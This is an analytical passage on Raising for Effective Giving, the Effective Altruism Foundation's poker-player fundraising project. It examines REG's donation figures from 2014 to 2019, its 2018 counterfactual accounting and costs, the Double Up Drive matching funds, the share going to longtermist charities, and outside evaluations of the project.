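| Period | Registered donations | Counterfactual donations |
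|---|---|---|
| July–December 2014 | $407,000 | – |
| January–June 2015 | $210,000 | – |
| July–December 2015 | – | – |
| 2016 | – | – |
| 2017 | just over $1 million before the December matching drive | about $4.4 million |
| 2018 | $7,474,296 | $5,160,435 |
| 2019 | – | "almost as good" as 2018, by EAF's forecast |
| 2020–2021 | – | – |

The two figures for 2017 look inconsistent because they date from different times. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) wrote its annual review while the December drive was still running, and thought the drive might turn REG's first million into as much as three million. The higher figure follows from EAF's review of its 2018 fundraising, where it reported that counterfactual donations from REG and regranting together had grown by $977,824 since 2017. The 2017 sum must therefore have been about $4.57 million, of which regranting probably accounted for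 less than $250,000.

These sums make it unlikely that the $14 million is a complete count of registered donations up to 2021. Registered donations for 2017 and 2018 alone must have come to almost $12 million, and EAF expected 2019 to be nearly as good as 2018. The total fits better with counterfactual donations, or with a registered total that EAF calculated around the start of 2019 and did not update. Neither reading is certain, because "over $14 million" is only a minimum.

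The earliest figures include money that REG raised for its parent organization, GBS Switzerland, which received $178,000 of the $617,000 raised in the first four quarters. EAF later removed gifts to REG and EAF from its figures for 2014 and 2015 and said that this changed them slightly. According to Dickens's breakdown, however, the parent organization received about 35% of the money raised in 2014.

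A few large gifts dominated REG's income from the start. The quarterly totals in Dickens's table jump from $38,000 to $369,000 and back to $57,000. Martin Jacobson's $250,000 equals about 40% of what REG raised in its first year. In 2017, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation, the poker site PokerStars gave about $230,000 in cooperation with REG, and its competitor 888poker gave $90,000. Benjamin Pollak donated $105,000 after finishing third in the World Series of Poker's main event, and Liv Boeree and Igor Kurganov gave half of a $273,964 prize. If EAF included all of these gifts in REG's first million dollars that year, they made up more than half of it. PokerStars and 888poker, as companies, had not taken the 2% pledge.

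### What EAF counted in 2018

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) published both measures together with a cost estimate only for 2018. The total for REG and regranting that year was $9,968,506. According to EAF, regranting accounted for $2,494,210, which leaves about $7.47 million for REG.

| 2018, in dollars | REG | Regranting |
|---|---|---|
| Registered donations | 7,474,296 | 2,494,210 |
| Counterfactual donations | 5,160,435 | 385,609 |
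| Expenses | 68,505 | 102,758 |
| Opportunity cost | 150,000 | 225,000 |
| Net result | 4,941,930 | 57,851 |

The Effective Altruism Foundation estimated the opportunity cost by multiplying the 1.5 full-time posts it had devoted to both projects by $250,000, its rough guess at what each person could have donated from a very well-paid job elsewhere. It then assigned 40% of the result to REG, the same share as for expenses.

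EAF credited itself with 69% of REG's registered donations but only about 15% of donations made through regranting. It assumed that most regranting donors had already decided to give and that the tax deduction merely led them to give more. It estimated the increase using a price elasticity of −1, meaning that donations rise by about 1% when giving becomes 1% cheaper. EAF's formula for the additional amount is A × (1 − √(1 − t)), where A is the amount donated and t is the donor's marginal tax rate. For a German donor with a tax rate of 33%, EAF credited itself with about €18 of every €100.

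EAF's formula doesn't quite match its assumption, because it uses the donor's total outlay instead of the price of giving one euro. With an elasticity of −1 in the usual sense, donors spend the same amount after tax whatever the price. A German who gives €100 at an after-tax cost of €67 would have given €67 without the deduction, so EAF could have claimed the other €33. EAF said it was not very confident in its approach. The correction would nearly double the regranting estimate but would not affect REG's, which EAF calculated differently.

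EAF credited REG with every donation made through the project's main website. It counted gifts made directly to a recommended charity only if the donor confirmed that REG's influence had been essential, which left out people who followed REG's recommendations without getting in touch. But EAF also assumed that none of REG's donors would have come across effective altruism in some other way, although it conceded that some probably would have. It considered both errors fairly minor because REG had played such a dominant part in poker players' giving. That argument is reasonable for the donors left out, but weaker for those who might have found effective altruism anyway, since by 2018 the press had been covering it for years.

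### The Double Up Drive

The Effective Altruism Foundation registered $5,437,174 from Dan Smith's Double Up Drive for 2018, about 73% of REG's total that year. It counted $3,251,377 of that amount as counterfactual.

EAF counted all $2,718,587 of the matching funds, exactly half of the money registered, because the matchers had learned about effective altruism through REG. It counted only part of the gifts they matched, since the charities had advertised the drive themselves and many of their supporters would have given anyway. For each donor of $10,000 or more, EAF looked at past donations and asked the donor and the charity how much the drive had mattered. Where it had no information, it assumed that the drive had caused 10% of the gift. The average for these large donors was 15%, which EAF also applied to all the smaller donors.

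The published numbers don't match this description. If EAF had counted 15% of the other donors' $2,718,587, it would have added about $408,000 to the matching funds, but the total of $3,251,377 implies that it added about $533,000, or nearly 20%. The $125,000 difference is about 2% of REG's counterfactual donations for the year.

Counting the matching funds in full matters far more, because they make up 53% of REG's counterfactual donations in 2018. REG may well have changed where the matchers gave by introducing them to effective altruism, but they might have given something to these charities anyway. For another December drive, according to Card Player, Smith and the Crowley brothers pledged to match $2 million. Other donors used up the pledge in less than three weeks, and the player Fedor Holz offered to match another $250,000. People with that much money and that many contacts could have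 raised a good deal without EAF's help.

REG's counterfactual donations in 2018 fall from $5.16 million to $3.8 million if the matchers would have given half of their money anyway, and to $2.44 million if they would have given all of it. The lowest figure is still about $11 for every dollar of REG's cost, including the opportunity cost, so REG looks worthwhile even on this very harsh assumption. But the size of its success depends heavily on what a few people would have done without it.

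EAF was much less sceptical about the money REG raised outside the drive. REG registered about $2.04 million of it, and EAF counted roughly 94% of that as counterfactual.

### The return on each dollar

The Effective Altruism Foundation reported in the summary of its review that each dollar spent on REG and regranting together raised another $32, but it gave the figure as $34 in the main text. Dividing the counterfactual donations by the expenses gives a little over $32, so the summary is right.

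REG's own return looks far higher, at about $75 for each dollar of expenses, or $24 once the opportunity cost is included. But these figures depend on how EAF split costs between the two projects. Its formula used the number and volume of donations, which are poor measures of staff time. Regranting involved 5,867 donations that year, most of which staff could process routinely, whereas a single large gift from a poker player might follow months of personal contact. The formula could have assigned too little of the cost to REG. Even if REG is charged for everything EAF spent on both projects, including the full opportunity cost, its return is still about $9 per dollar. The expenses also covered EAF's unsuccessful experiments with blockchain donors and German philanthropists, so they slightly overstate what the two projects cost.

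A more serious problem is that EAF compared the 2018 donations, which it credited mainly to earlier fundraising, with that year's expenses alone. Expenses for the two projects had fallen from $289,618 in 2017 to $171,263 as EAF put less effort into REG, while donations rose. The return per dollar spent therefore doubled, from about $16 to $32. The return for the two years combined was about $22, but this still leaves out spending from 2014 to 2016, when REG first met many of its donors.

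EAF's accounting was stricter than was usual among small fundraising charities because it included the opportunity cost. In a comment that Dickens added to his post in 2015, Carl Shulman pointed out that another such charity, Charity Science, undervalued its staff's time when it reported raising $9 for every dollar spent. Dickens thought this was less of a problem for REG.

### The share for longtermist charities

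If the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) meant registered donations, the 34% of REG's 2018 money that went to longtermist charities comes to about $2.5 million, not $1.75 million. EAF's forecast of around 15% had covered regranting as well, so the fairest comparison is with the 32% it reported for both projects combined, about twice the forecast. Of the combined money, 40% went to global health and development, 23% to animal welfare and 6% to other causes.

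This share had been much smaller in REG's first year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received $53,000 in the first four quarters, all of it in the spring of 2015. That was 9% of what REG raised, or 12% excluding the gifts to GBS Switzerland. Ruairi Donnelly, then REG's director, told Dickens that he was meeting more donors interested in the far future and hoped to move more money to such work. The 2017 PokerStars gift went entirely to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied risks to humanity's long-term future.

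Donnelly's hope was therefore well founded, but one year's figure is weak evidence of what REG's donors would have supported later. A few matchers provided more than half of the counterfactual money in 2018, and a change in their preferences could have greatly raised or lowered the share.

### Outside assessments

In 2015, before REG had raised most of its money, Dickens made the most detailed outside assessment of it. He doubted that all of REG's recommended charities did equal good, so he weighted donations by recipient. In one version of his estimate, a dollar for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute counted in full, and a dollar for Animal Charity Evaluators, which researches animal charities, counted as 50 cents. A dollar for GBS Switzerland or for groups promoting vegetarianism counted as 20 cents. Most of the remaining money had gone to charities recommended by GiveWell, an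 evaluator best known for its work on global poverty, and he counted this money at 10 cents on the dollar.

With these weights, the $617,000 shrank to about $156,000. Dickens assumed that REG had spent $100,000 by the middle of 2015, so a dollar given to REG did as much good as about $1.56 given directly to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A second version, which gave animal charities the highest weights, produced a return of about $1.45. Dickens acknowledged that the weights were guesses, and a donor who cared most about malaria would have rejected them and found REG far more valuable. He was unsure whether AI safety or animal welfare mattered more, but he didn't have to choose between them, because REG seemed to beat a direct gift on either view.

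Dickens described his result as a fall from 10:1 to 1.5:1, but the 10:1 ratio was for 2014 alone. His table gives about 6:1 for the whole period before weighting, or 4.4:1 without the gifts to GBS Switzerland. He wrote that he would probably not donate if the ratio fell to 5:1 and REG did not raise more for the far future, so REG was closer to his cutoff than it appeared. He still gave REG his entire donation budget for the year.

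A commenter questioned whether REG could make good use of another donation, since a small budget doesn't by itself show that a charity needs money. REG answered that it had six months of reserves and wanted twelve. It had also turned down a marketing specialist with ten years in the poker industry because it couldn't afford to hire her, and it wanted someone to organise charity tournaments. Another commenter had heard second-hand, a year earlier, that two people involved in the project thought the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff was enough.

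*More on REG's Room for More Funding* cites REG's statement to Dickens that about 70% of high-earning poker players had already heard of it. Dickens expected returns to fall quickly once REG had grown to about twice its size, which made expansion into other fields important. New York had just declared daily fantasy sports illegal gambling. Dickens estimated that this would shrink the fantasy sports market by 20% and that REG would get a fifth of its money from that market, so the decision made REG look only 4% worse. A commenter thought he was underestimating the risk that other states would follow. REG replied that it had not yet spent much time on fantasy sports and was more excited about its new work in trading and finance.

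In 2017 the Effective Altruism Foundation concluded, as the sceptics had, that REG's model was difficult to apply outside poker, and thought it could have realised this some months earlier. Dickens's doubts about poker itself proved too pessimistic, at least about money. REG recorded about twelve times as much in donations in 2018 as in its first four quarters, largely because a few rich players and their friends gave on a scale that the 2% pledge had never produced. By then Dickens had withdrawn his advice to donors. In an update to his post after the winter fundraising season, he wrote that he no longer knew enough about REG's finances and would not give more without learning how it would use the money.

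Other outside support came from individual donors who published much less analysis. Aceso Under Glass' *2015 donations* (2015) records a $5,000 gift to REG from a blogger who was generally sceptical of fundraising charities, especially those that count pledges people may not fulfil for decades, but who made an exception for REG because of its very specific mission. An EA Forum user wrote in *on running fundraisers for weird charities* (January 2016) that they suspected REG was the most promising place to donate. The post linked to Dickens's assessment, so the user's view may not be independent of his.

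There seems to be no comparable outside assessment of REG's results from 2017 onwards, so the figures for REG's largest years rest on EAF's own judgement of what its donors would otherwise have done. Rethink Priorities, a research group, built a more detailed model for RC Forward, a similar donation service, and EAF considered using parts of it in future estimates.
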